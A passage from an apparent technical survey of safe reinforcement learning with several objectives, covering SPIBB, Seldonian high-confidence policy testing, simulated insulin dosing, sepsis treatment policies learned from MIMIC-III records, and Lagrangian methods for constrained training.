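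These algorithms extend the single-reward version of SPIBB. A multi-objective version of MCTS-SPIBB seems possible, since the advantage rule needs only the advantages in the agent's current state, and simulations could estimate those for each objective. But the estimates would contain random error, so a policy could satisfy the rule by chance, and the proven guarantee that no objective gets worse in the estimated model would hold only approximately.

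Neural networks can handle problems with too many states to list. Laroche and colleagues tested a network version of their method on a simulated navigation task, as did Nadjahi and colleagues, and both versions improved on the baseline. In such a task the agent may never see exactly the same state twice, so the algorithm has to replace the counts with an estimate of how familiar each situation is. The proofs don't cover this case, and Satija and colleagues left it to future work. When they applied their method to hospital records, they grouped similar situations into a limited number of states. The guarantees then also depend on whether knowing the group is enough to predict what happens next.

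## Testing a candidate policy before it is used

A designer may want to hold back some of the records and use them to check the finished policy, because the theorems behind count-based methods rule out very little at the settings tested so far. This check works regardless of how the learner found the policy, including in problems with too many states to count.

### The Seldonian framework

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, gave this idea a general form. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it keeps the chance of returning a badly behaved solution below a level that the user chooses. The user supplies a measure g, which is positive when behaviour is unacceptable, and a failure probability δ. The algorithm a must then satisfy

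P( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data and a(D) is the solution that the algorithm returns. For a non-degradation requirement without an allowance, g is the baseline's return minus the new policy's.

A typical Seldonian algorithm has three steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose one candidate.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper bound on g that holds with probability 1 − δ. If the bound is zero or less, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

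Splitting the data matters because a learner that searches through many policies will find some that look good by luck. Thomas and colleagues (2015), working with a single reward, point out that testing just two policies on the same data can double the error rate to 2δ. They used a fifth of the data to choose the candidate and kept the rest for the test. They also took the test into account when choosing, since a candidate with a slightly lower estimated return but less uncertainty may be more likely to pass.

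If a system is already in use, the user keeps it when the algorithm returns "no solution found." The algorithm can return this result because there is too little data or because no policy meets the requirement, and the user can't tell which. Explaining the result is an open problem, according to Thomas and colleagues.

The guarantee means that if a hospital could collect 1,000 datasets and run the algorithm on each with δ = 0.05, at most about 50 runs would return a policy that breaks the requirement. It doesn't mean that a policy that has passed the test is 95% likely to be good, because if only 100 of the 1,000 runs returned a policy, half of those policies could be bad without violating the guarantee. Satija and colleagues state their requirement in terms of the probability given the records in hand, so a test of this kind doesn't strictly establish that it is met.

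### What the user has to specify

The user expresses each requirement as an extra reward function that scores a whole episode (one run of the task). The simplest version gives −1 to an episode with a bad outcome and 0 to any other. A candidate policy then meets the requirement if it produces bad outcomes no more often than the baseline. UMass' *AI Safety*, an online overview of the work, gives the example of a medical researcher who looks at traces of a patient's blood sugar and labels those that fall dangerously low. The researcher doesn't need to know which insulin pump settings cause the problem.

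In the supplement to their paper, Thomas and colleagues argue that this makes their algorithm easy to use. The user needs no training in statistics, no further data analysis and no detailed knowledge of how the environment responds to actions. The only settings to tune are the extra reward functions and their failure probabilities.

The supplement contrasts this with choosing a penalty weight for a simulated program that predicts the ability of job applicants from two groups. The smallest penalty weight that kept the average difference in prediction error between the groups below 0.1 was about 4.9, which the researchers could find only by generating far more data than a real user would have.

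The researchers didn't study any users, so the argument about ease of use is based on the inputs the algorithm requires. Someone who can recognise a bad outcome may still not know how to make some of the hard decisions that remain. The supplement gives the example of deciding whether a slight increase in mildly low blood sugar would be acceptable in return for a large reduction in high blood sugar, and how to define "slight" and "mildly".

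### Estimating a policy's return from the baseline's records

The held-out episodes come from the baseline, so the algorithm has to estimate how the candidate would have done. Importance sampling does this by giving each episode a weight, which is the product over all its steps of

candidate's probability of the recorded action / baseline's probability of that action.

The average of the weighted returns is then an estimate of the candidate's return.

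Suppose a candidate policy for the delivery robot takes the fast route on 80% of trips and the slow route on 20%. The baseline takes each route half the time, so fast trips get a weight of 1.6 and slow trips get 0.4. The estimated delivery value is 0.5 × 1.6 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0 = 8, which is the candidate's true value.

This fails for a candidate that always takes the medium route, because the baseline never does. Every recorded trip gets a weight of zero, so the estimates of delivery value and harm are both zero. The true values are 6 and 1, so both estimates are too low, which makes the candidate look safer than it is. Thomas and colleagues' 2015 algorithm rescales every return to between 0 and 1, with higher numbers better, so actions missing from the data can only make a candidate look worse.

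When episodes are long, the weights can also vary so much that a few episodes dominate the average. Suppose each episode has 20 decisions between two actions, and the baseline picks each action half the time. If the candidate picks one of them 75% of the time, the weights range from about a millionth to more than 3,000. By a common rule of thumb, 400 recorded episodes then give about as much information as 5 episodes of the candidate itself. Satija and colleagues acknowledge this high variance, and in their main gridworld comparison they used a "doubly robust" estimator, which reduces it by combining importance sampling with a learned model.

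### A test for several objectives

Satija and colleagues test each objective separately. For objective k, the candidate passes if

estimated return − t × s / √n ≥ the baseline's average return in the records

where n is the number of held-out episodes, s is the standard deviation of the weighted returns, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. With d objectives, they choose t so that each lower bound is wrong with probability at most δ/d. The chance that at least one of several errors happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the total is at most δ. In the general framework, by contrast, each requirement has its own failure probability.

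For example, suppose a candidate is tested on 400 held-out episodes, and its estimated gain over the baseline is 0.5 on every objective, with a per-episode standard deviation of 4. The standard error is 4/√400 = 0.2. The table shows the result for δ = 0.1.

| Objectives | Failure probability for each | t | Lower bound on each gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.24 | Pass |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.65 | 0.17 | Pass |
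| 5 | 0.02 | 2.06 | 0.09 | Pass |
| 17 | 0.0059 | 2.53 | −0.01 | Fail |

Dividing δ adds less to the number of episodes needed than the last row suggests, because about 410 would have been enough for the same estimates to pass with 17 objectives. The greater difficulty is that the estimates vary by chance and the candidate has to pass every test. If the true gain is 0.5 on each objective and the errors are independent, an 80% chance of passing every test requires about 540 held-out episodes with two objectives and about 1,440 with 17. This may be one reason the importance-sampling method, like the count-based one, mostly returned the baseline when Satija and colleagues tried more than 17 objectives. Another is that it used the advantage rule to find its candidates.

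### Falling back to a mixture

If a candidate fails the test, the designer can try a policy between it and the baseline. Satija and colleagues mix the two policies' action probabilities, with the baseline's share ranging from 0% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points. They return the best mixture that passes, or the baseline if none does.

Mixing makes the estimates less noisy because the weights stay closer to 1. In the example with 20 decisions, an equal mixture picks the favoured action 62.5% of the time instead of 75%. The 400 recorded episodes then give estimates about as precise as 120 episodes collected with the mixture itself would, compared with 5 for the unmixed candidate. Mixing also makes any improvement smaller. It is unlikely to help if the candidate really is worse on some objective, since a small step towards a worse policy usually makes results on that objective slightly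 worse.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) criticises Seldonian algorithms because they can certify the solution they return but can't regulate a policy that someone else has trained. Mixing partly answers this criticism, because a designer can mix any policy with the baseline if the action probabilities of both are known. However, the mixture may be close to the baseline.

### Simulated diabetes care

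Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. Too little insulin before a meal leaves blood sugar high, while too much can make it low enough to cause confusion, coma or death. They used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials for testing treatments before clinical use. Most of the experiments simulated one adult who ate three meals a day, of random sizes and at random times.

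A simple formula set the dose before each meal:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR

The two settings, CF and CR, have to suit each patient. A physician would propose a range for each setting, and the baseline picked new values at random from those ranges every day. Without this variation, the records would contain no evidence about other settings. The ranges included some settings that often caused low blood sugar.

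The primary reward penalised the squared distance from the target, and the penalty was twice as large below the target as above it. The requirement was that the new policy's average on the low-blood-sugar part of this penalty be no worse than the baseline's. The failure probability was 5%.

The algorithm chose among 27 candidates, each of which picked settings at random from a different quarter of the physician's ranges. With so few candidates, it didn't need to split the data. It tested all 27 on the same records and divided δ by 28, with one share for each candidate and one for an upper bound on the baseline's return. It returned the candidate with the highest estimated primary reward among those that passed. The comparison algorithm used the same estimates but didn't require candidates to pass the test, so it returned the one with the highest estimated primary reward of all 27.

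The researchers ran 200 trials for each amount of data. The standard learner often chose a policy that increased low blood sugar, even though its reward penalised this, because its estimates from a few weeks of records were unreliable. The Seldonian learner never did so. It began to change the policy with about one month of data, and with about five months it changed it in every trial. (The supplement describes five months as roughly 180 days, which is nearer six.) The Seldonian learner's new policies also never had a lower primary return than the baseline.

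The test caused little delay. The standard learner was safe in at least 95% of trials once it had about 75 days of data, and the Seldonian learner began to return new policies often at about the same point. The test therefore mostly blocked changes that the data couldn't yet support.

The researchers also tried other requirements on the same patient, one at a time.

| What must not get worse | Trials per amount of data | Result |
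|---|---|---|
| Low blood sugar, weighted by severity | 200 | Never got worse |
| Time with low blood sugar | 32 | Got worse in well under 5% of trials, but the learner needed more data |
| Time with high blood sugar | 32 | "No solution found" in every trial |
| Primary return | 32 | Met the 5% limit |

The second requirement probably needed more data because it counts only the minutes below a threshold, while the first uses every reading below the target. A user who labels episodes as good or bad may also need more data.

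The third result followed from the choice of candidates, all 27 of which either increased the time with high blood sugar or lowered the primary return. In the main experiment, where nothing protected against high blood sugar, the new policies often increased it. When the researchers started from a worse range of settings, the learner reduced both high and low blood sugar while protecting only against low blood sugar. For all ten simulated adults, the rate of violations stayed well below 5% for each of the four requirements.

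These results are encouraging, but each experiment enforced only one requirement, so they provide limited evidence about enforcing several at once. The algorithm also doesn't check that the primary return improves unless the designer adds that as a second requirement.

The Seldonian learner's perfect record in the main experiment also depended partly on a model of a similar patient, which the researchers used to reduce the noise in their estimates. Without that model, the learner sometimes made low blood sugar more common, though in well under 5% of trials. The researchers say their policies are not ready for patients. The dosing formula ignores insulin still active from earlier injections, and the simulation leaves out physical activity, which can have a large effect on blood sugar.

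### The t-test's assumption

The t-test assumes that the average of the weighted returns follows a normal distribution. Satija and colleagues call this "technically false" but reasonable, because an average over many independent episodes is usually close to normal. Algorithms that rely on such an assumption, including the diabetes algorithm, are only "quasi-Seldonian" in the 2019 framework.

Stricter tests avoid the assumption but need much more data. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, requires only a known range for the weighted returns. With a range of 50 and an estimated gain of 0.5, the policy in the two-objective example needs about 15,000 held-out episodes to pass, compared with about 175 for the t-test. Satija and colleagues tried a less demanding inequality of the same type and still found its results very conservative.

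In 2015, Thomas and colleagues measured how often 95% lower bounds were wrong on artificial data with occasional very high values, which are typical of weighted returns. They ran 100,000 trials for each sample size, from 20 to 2,000 values. The assumption-free bound was never wrong. The t-test's error rate was below 5% with small samples and approached 5% with large ones. A bootstrap method, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, had an error rate close to 5% at every sample size.

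This is reassuring only when the extreme values are high. If a requirement concerns a rare disaster, the extreme values are very low, and the t-test can make a policy look safer than it is. Suppose one episode in 1,000 ends in a disaster that lowers the return by 1,000, an average loss of 1 per episode. A sample of 400 episodes has a 67% chance of containing no disaster. The t-test would then detect neither the loss nor any uncertainty about it.

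### The baseline's return and reused test data

Satija and colleagues compare the candidate's lower bound with the baseline's average return in the records, as if that average were exact. If the recorded episodes happened to go badly, the candidate only has to meet a standard below the baseline's true return. In the two-objective example, if the baseline's average has an independent standard error of 0.2, the standard error of the difference is about 0.28, and the lower bound on the gain falls from 0.17 to 0.03.

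The diabetes algorithm accounts for this uncertainty with an upper bound on the baseline's return, but this is more cautious than necessary because it assumes the worst case for both the candidate and the baseline at once. A designer could instead subtract each episode's actual return from its weighted return and apply the t-test to the differences.

Testing several mixtures creates another gap in the guarantee. Satija and colleagues test up to ten policies on the same held-out data, but their proof divides δ only by the number of objectives. In the worst case, the failure probability could be ten times as high as stated. The increase is probably much smaller because neighbouring mixtures tend to pass or fail together, and in the gridworlds the failure rate stayed below the 10% limit. Dividing δ by the number of mixtures as well would close the gap, but the two-objective candidate would then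 fail, with a lower bound of −0.02. The 2015 algorithm avoids the problem by choosing the mixture on the training data, so it uses the held-out data for only one test.

The same problem arises when a candidate fails and the designer adjusts it and retests it on the same data, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Thomas and colleagues suggest studying "reusable holdout" methods, which are meant to allow several tests on one dataset, but their own algorithms don't include them.

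### Changed conditions and repeated updates

All these tests assume that future conditions will resemble those in the records. But a patient's metabolism may change, and a website's advertisements may reach different customers. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues noted that advertisers often retrain their policies every day for this reason, and that the guarantees are only approximate when conditions change.

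According to *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), Chandak and colleagues extended the approach in 2020 to environments that change over time, keeping the candidate search and safety test. *Conformal Policy Control* describes a 2022 extension for cases where the mix of people differs between training and use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the basic split-and-test design to language models.

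Frequent retraining adds risk, because each run could return a bad policy. Thomas and colleagues show that if each run does so with probability at most δ, the probability of at least one bad policy in k runs can be as high as kδ, up to a maximum of 100%. With δ = 0.05, this bound reaches 100% after 20 runs. If the errors were independent and each run failed with probability δ, the probability after 20 runs would be 64%.

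A designer who plans ten updates can give each of them a tenth of δ. If the number of updates is unknown, the first can get half of δ, the second a quarter, and so on, but each test then needs stronger evidence than the last. Thomas and colleagues suggest confidence sequences, bounds that hold at every sample size at once, so that a designer can check the data as it arrives. They leave designing such an algorithm to future work.

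Errors can also accumulate. If a test wrongly accepts a worse policy and that policy becomes the new baseline, later policies are held only to its lower standard. Comparing every new policy with the original baseline prevents this, as it does with allowances that add up, but the records of that baseline get older with each update, and conditions may have changed since they were collected.

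## A medical example: sepsis treatment from hospital records

Satija and colleagues also tested their methods on hospital records, where nobody knows the true return of a new policy. The task was treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors in intensive care repeatedly give these patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the right doses for each patient are still uncertain.

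### The records and the two rewards

The records come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays, and cover 20,954 patients with sepsis, about 14% of whom died. Satija and colleagues followed an earlier setup by Komorowski and colleagues, which divides each stay into four-hour steps. At each step, 48 variables such as age, heart rate and blood test results describe the patient. A clustering algorithm sorts these descriptions into 750 groups, each of which is a state. An action combines one of five dose levels of fluids with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, so there are 25 possible actions. The baseline policy is the clinicians' actual treatment decisions.

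The first reward is 100 at the end of the stay if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies. The second is −10 each time the policy chooses a treatment that appears fewer than 10 times in the training records for that state. The rare-treatment score below is the return from the second reward with its sign reversed, so lower is better. The clinicians' score of 13.58 corresponds to about 1.4 rare treatments per patient.

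The records contain little evidence about whether a rare treatment is harmful, and doctors may have had good reasons to avoid it. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt Komorowski's model and found a state where it recommended such a treatment. Most of the patients' measurements in this state were normal, and doctors most often gave 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressors. The learned policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor, which doctors had chosen 6 times out of 632. One patient in this state was recovering well from heart surgery, and the recommended treatment would probably have increased her risk of fluid in the lungs.

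### Penalising rare treatments or deleting them

The earlier work dealt with rare treatments by deleting them from the data, so that the learner could never choose them. The designer then has to decide how rare is too rare, and a bad choice can make the learned policy much worse. Satija and colleagues tested a cut-off of 100 records instead of 10. A learner that maximised survival on the remaining data had a survival score of 11.26, compared with 65.95 for the clinicians. Keeping all the data and giving rare treatments their own reward produced a policy that scored 86.75.

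The number of records helps explain the low score. The averages that Satija and colleagues report imply about 270 records per state, spread over 25 treatments. At most two treatments in a typical state can therefore reach 100 records, and in some states perhaps none does. A learner with a separate reward can still use the evidence that the cut-off deletes, and can choose a rare treatment when its estimated benefit is large enough. But a cut-off of 100 is an extreme test. Deleting only treatments with fewer than 10 records would remove much less data and might lower the score far less.

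However, a separate reward doesn't ban any particular treatment, because the requirement allows a policy to replace one rare treatment with another as long as the total doesn't rise. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that designers shouldn't express absolute clinical prohibitions only as large penalties, because a learner can offset a penalty with a gain elsewhere. A designer who knows that a treatment is unacceptable should remove it from the available actions.

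### Results under four sets of weights

The researchers split the patients into training, validation and test groups ten times and averaged the test results. Each cell below gives the survival score followed by the rare-treatment score. Bold marks a result worse than the clinicians' score, which was 64.78 for survival and 13.58 for rare treatments.

| Weights (survival, avoiding rare treatments) | Weighted sum only | Weighted sum with the advantage rule | Multi-objective SPIBB | Importance sampling with a safety test |
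|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 97.68 / **27.64** | 91.62 / **15.18** | 66.11 / 13.42 | 65.95 / 13.37 |
| 1, 1 | 87.17 / 2.41 | 86.77 / 2.53 | 86.77 / 2.53 | 86.37 / 2.58 |
| 0, 1 | **58.27** / 0.04 | 76.05 / 0.07 | 76.07 / 0.07 | 76.54 / 0.09 |
| 0, 0 | **−89.39** / **22.99** | **60.27** / **18.40** | 67.73 / 13.24 | 65.95 / 13.37 |

The last two methods met both requirements under every set of weights. The plain weighted sum did so only with equal weights. It doubled the use of rare treatments when all the weight was on survival, and it lowered survival when all the weight was on avoiding rare treatments.

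With equal weights, the plain weighted sum scored slightly better on both objectives than Multi-objective SPIBB, so a designer who happened to guess these weights wouldn't have needed the requirements. Satija and colleagues call this a rare case and point to their gridworlds, where such weights were hard to find. What equal weights mean also depends on how the rewards are scaled. Survival and death are 200 points apart and a rare treatment subtracts 10 points, so equal weights make one rare treatment as bad as a 5-percentage-point increase in the risk of death (ignoring discounting), a trade-off few doctors would arrive at on their own.

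The row with both weights at zero tests the requirements by themselves. Every policy has a weighted sum of zero, so the plain learner could not rank them, and it ended up with a policy under which nearly every patient would die, according to the estimate. Multi-objective SPIBB could not rank them either, but it was limited to policies that stayed close to the clinicians' and looked no worse on either objective. Its policy scored about 3 points higher than the clinicians' on survival and slightly better on rare treatments. This is the experiment's clearest evidence that the requirements can protect a designer whose weights are useless.

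The importance-sampling method probably returned the clinicians' own policy unchanged in the first and last rows. It scored 65.95 in both, which matches the clinicians' score in the test with a cut-off of 100.

### Why the weights still mattered

The requirements prevented losses under all four sets of weights, but the gain in survival ranged from about 1 to 22 points. Oddly, Multi-objective SPIBB improved survival least when survival had all the weight, less even than when it had none.

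This couldn't happen if the learner had the true returns and could choose from the same policies each time. The equal-weights policy meets both requirements and scores 86.77 on survival, so a learner optimizing only for survival would choose that policy or one with a higher survival score. The cause is ε, which limits how far the new policy may move from the clinicians' policy where records are scarce. The researchers tuned ε on the validation patients, and the best setting depended on the weights. The next table shows the test results at several settings.

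| Limit ε | Weight on survival only: survival / rare treatments | Equal weights: survival / rare treatments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 66.11 / 13.42 | 66.02 / 13.15 |
| 0.1 | 73.70 / 12.30 | 74.34 / 9.32 |
| 1 | 84.03 / **15.54** | 81.39 / 4.64 |
| No limit | 91.62 / **15.18** | 86.77 / 2.53 |

At the two strictest settings, the weights made almost no difference to survival. As the limit loosened, the survival-only learner began to use more rare treatments than the clinicians. The advantage rule should have prevented this, but it relies on estimates from the training patients, which didn't hold for the test patients. The learner with equal weights was also trained to avoid rare treatments and stayed well within the requirement, so it could move much further from the clinicians' policy. Its result in the main table is the same as its result with no limit.

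Putting some weight on each requirement can therefore help the primary objective, because it keeps the policy away from the point where a small estimation error would make it violate a requirement. A designer could also try several sets of weights and keep the policy with the best survival score among those that pass. That policy would need a final test on new patients.

### Vasopressor recommendations

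Satija and colleagues also checked how often each policy recommended vasopressors in the 722 of 750 states where the clinicians' most common choice was to give none. The table shows the results.

| Policy | States with vasopressors recommended | Of these, large doses |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, survival only | 562 | 295 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB, equal weights | 93 | 47 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB, avoiding rare treatments only | 134 | 70 |

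The survival-only policy also recommended treatments that clinicians rarely gave. On average, a recommended treatment made up 3% of the treatments recorded in its state, or about five records. The averages were 25% and 61 records for Multi-objective SPIBB with equal weights, and 51% and 138 records for the clinicians' most common choices.

The large fall from 562 to 93 comes from a comparison that changes both the method and the weights. With equal weights, the plain weighted sum had almost the same scores as Multi-objective SPIBB, so it might have recommended vasopressors about as rarely. The second reward probably explains most of the fall. The comparison also doesn't include Multi-objective SPIBB with all the weight on survival, which would have isolated the effect of the requirements.

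### How far to trust the scores

None of these policies was used to treat patients. The scores are off-policy estimates, and Satija and colleagues warn readers not to assume the policies are ready for use in intensive care.

Some of the estimates are implausible. Survivors spent an average of 57 hours in intensive care, or about 14 steps, and the discount factor was 0.99. If every patient survived and lengths of stay did not change, the average survival score would be about 88. A score of 97.68 would require every patient to survive and leave after two or three steps. Even the 86.77 for Multi-objective SPIBB would require deaths to fall from 14% to around 1%, unless stays also became much shorter.

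Ji and colleagues found a likely reason in the model they rebuilt, which was biased towards discharge. For example, it predicted that patients would leave intensive care within four hours of receiving large doses of vasopressors, although doctors normally wean patients off these drugs and monitor them before discharge. Satija and colleagues used doubly robust estimators, which are meant to use the records to correct such errors. But when a policy's recommendations match only 3% or even 25% of recorded treatments, almost no patient's record matches the policy for 14 steps, so the estimators can correct very little.

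The two estimators' results also differ by more than the margin by which some methods meet the requirement. With all the weight on survival, the advantage rule without a deviation limit had a rare-treatment score of 15.18 under one estimator, which breaks the requirement, and 13.56 under the other, which just meets it. Multi-objective SPIBB met the requirement under both, but by less than 0.2.

The theory doesn't fill this gap. Satija and colleagues set δ to 1 for Multi-objective SPIBB and tuned only ε, so the bound holds with a probability of at least zero, which guarantees nothing. Setting δ to 0.1 would have changed the error bounds by only about 0.2%, but even with that change, the bound at the strictest setting in the main results (ε = 0.01) would allow a loss of 100 points on survival. The evidence that the requirements held is therefore the test scores.

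### Hidden causes and four-hour steps

More records of the same kind wouldn't fix confounding. A confounder affects both the treatment and the outcome, and if it is missing from the state, it can make a treatment look better or worse than it is. Ji and colleagues describe a simple case in which doctors treat sick patients aggressively and sick patients die more often. If the state doesn't record how sick a patient is, never treating anyone looks like a good policy. Earlier studies of sepsis had found high estimated scores for a policy that gives no drugs. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, also found that confounding biased their learned policies against aggressive treatment.

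Sorting patients into 750 groups can create this problem even when the records contain the relevant measurements, because patients in one group may differ in how sick they are. Some information is missing altogether. According to *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023), doctors in MIMIC-III probably based treatment decisions partly on information outside the database.

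*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) gives an example. Doctors often stop vasopressors because a dying patient is moving to comfort care, not because the patient has recovered, and the records don't label the reason. Komorowski's setup excludes patients who were taken off vasopressors by the end of the recorded period and died within the next 24 hours, but this rule can't identify every move to comfort care. The rare-treatment reward doesn't help either, because stopping vasopressors is common.

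Confounding also limits newer studies. OVISS, a 2025 study of more than 14,000 patients, used reinforcement learning to decide when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor, and projected that following its policy would reduce the odds of death by 19%. *ABC'S of AI*, a commentary for clinicians, gives this result an E-value of 1.46. An unrecorded factor could therefore account for the whole benefit if it were associated with both the treatment and death by risk ratios of at least 1.46, a fairly modest association.

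The four-hour steps may also cause errors. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients. Steps of one and two hours gave the best overall results with one way of modelling the clinicians' behaviour, but the pattern changed with another. The results were also off-policy estimates, so they can't show which policy would help patients most.

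In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) avoided this limitation by using a diabetes simulator, where they could run each policy and measure its true return. They trained three algorithms on records with irregular decision times, and on the same records grouped into fixed time steps. With four-hour steps, all three produced policies that did worse than the baseline. Yet off-policy evaluation on the grouped records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as those the policies achieved.

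One cause is that grouping records into time steps can reverse the order of events. Frost and colleagues examined cases in real intensive care records where a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell within the same step. In more than 70% of them, the grouped data made the reading look like a result of the change rather than its trigger.

This is a serious problem for a non-degradation requirement, because a designer who used the grouped records to check whether a policy meets the requirement could approve one that violates it. The result may not fully apply to sepsis, because Frost and colleagues studied a different disease, chose the decision times at random and didn't test algorithms that, like Multi-objective SPIBB, estimate a model.

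Testing on patients would settle the question, but it is rare. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of policies learned from records. Only three had tested the policies in a prospective human trial, and 45 relied entirely on past data. Zhao considers retrospective results a useful early step because they can identify promising treatments and rule out policies with too little data behind them. The next steps would be to check the policy at other hospitals, run it alongside doctors without affecting care, and then conduct a controlled trial.

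## Training by trial and error under several requirements

A learner that can act in its environment or a simulator can run a new policy and measure every return instead of estimating it from old records. The usual way to enforce requirements is then to train on the primary objective minus a penalty for each cost, adjusting the penalties (the Lagrange multipliers) during training. However, the learner may break the requirements while learning to meet them.

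### Adjusting the multiplier

For the delivery robot with a harm limit of 2, the learner repeats two steps. It finds the route with the highest delivery value minus μ times harm, and then updates the multiplier μ:

new μ = max( 0, μ + step size × (measured harm − 2) )

The table shows the first five rounds with a step size of 0.5 and a multiplier that starts at 0.

| Round | Multiplier μ | Score: fast | Score: medium | Score: slow | Route chosen | Harm | Next μ |
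|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | **10** | 6 | 0 | Fast | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | **6** | 5 | 0 | Fast | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | **4** | 0 | Medium | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | **4.5** | 0 | Medium | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | **6** | 5 | 0 | Fast | 4 | 2 |

From round 3 onwards, the robot repeats the cycle medium, medium, fast. Each cycle averages a delivery value of 7.33 and a harm of 2, the same as the best mixture within the limit achieves. But none of the individual policies is that mixture, and every third one causes twice the permitted harm.

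A smaller step size doesn't stop the cycle. With a step of 0.05, the multiplier ends up between 1.3 and 1.4, close to the correct value of 4/3, but the robot still repeats medium, medium, fast. It also takes the fast route for the first 14 rounds instead of the first two, because the multiplier rises more slowly.

A neural network changes its policy gradually instead of jumping between routes, which can make the cycle less severe, but oscillation is still common. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a multiplier that reacts too slowly lets the policy break its limits, while one that reacts too aggressively makes the policy overcautious. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the algorithm always picks the exact best multiplier for the current policy, so the multiplier jumps from zero to its maximum as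 soon as the cost crosses the limit. The paper replaces this jump with a smooth response.

Whether training oscillates also depends on the limit. According to *ReLOAD* (2023), very strict or very loose limits rarely cause oscillation, because one objective then dominates. With a harm limit of 4, the multiplier stays at zero and the robot always takes the fast route. With a limit of 0, the multiplier rises until the robot takes the slow route, then stays constant.

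### The average policy and the final policy

The usual guarantees for this kind of training apply to the average of all the policies, as in the robot's cycle. To use that average, the designer has to store every policy and pick one at random for each run. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that this takes a lot of memory and that the policy picked may seriously violate the limits. In practice, people therefore use the final policy, which has no such guarantee. The robot's final policy takes the medium route if training stops after round 100, but the fast route if it stops one round later.

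A simple precaution is to save policies during training, test them, and keep the best one that meets the limit. For the robot, this would be the policy that takes the medium route.

Another approach is to improve the multiplier's update. The ordinary update responds only to the violations accumulated so far. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, added two terms from control engineering, one for the size of the current violation and one for how fast it is changing. This reduced oscillation and overshoot in simulated control tasks. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them. This method, too, was tested only in simulation.

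Such a controller could not make the delivery robot settle on the best mixture of routes, though, because under any penalty proportional to harm, at least one individual route scores as well as or better than the mixture.

The augmented Lagrangian method used by Lu and colleagues makes this possible with a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. For the robot, the learner would maximise

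delivery value − (β/2) × max( 0, average harm − 2 + μ/β )²

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, their update rule again moves the multiplier by half of the excess harm. Starting from a multiplier of 0, the average harm is 3.33 in the first round, then 2.67, 2.33 and 2.17, and it keeps approaching 2. The final policy is then very close to the best mixture, so nobody has to store the earlier ones.

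Lu and colleagues prove that the final policy converges in problems with a finite number of states and actions, and for one simple class of policies in larger problems. The proven rate is slow, since halving the error may take 64 times as many policy-gradient calculations. In a small gridworld, their method converged smoothly while a standard method oscillated. On larger robot-control tasks, their method did about as well as established ones, so its practical advantage there is less clear.

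*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) shows why methods shouldn't be judged by oscillation alone. In its experiment, a standard method oscillated and its final policy broke the limit. The controller by Stooke and colleagues barely oscillated, but its reward was far below the best possible. The paper's own two methods met the limit with a nearly optimal reward.

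### Violations during training

Training can be unsafe even when the final policy is good. In the augmented Lagrangian example, every policy on the way to the best mixture slightly exceeds the harm limit. In the original example, the robot broke the limit in 34 of the first 100 rounds, even though its average harm over those rounds was 2.02, which looks almost perfect.

In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) call this "error cancellation", because a round well within the limit makes up for one that breaks it. The robot's total after 100 rounds is 2 with cancellation, but 68 if we add up only the excess harm. Müller and colleagues prove that a modified algorithm can make the total without cancellation grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The average violation per round then shrinks towards zero, but some violations still happen.

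Violations during training matter if the policy is trained on real streets, where each of those 34 rounds would do damage. In a simulator, a violation does no harm, so the designer can concentrate on the final policy.

Another way to reduce violations is to reward the agent for staying within the limit, instead of only penalising it for going over. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a fixed penalty function that turns into a small bonus below the limit. The bonus levels off to keep the agent from becoming too cautious to reach its goal. On two of three sets of simulated tasks, their method had the lowest violations of all the methods they compared.

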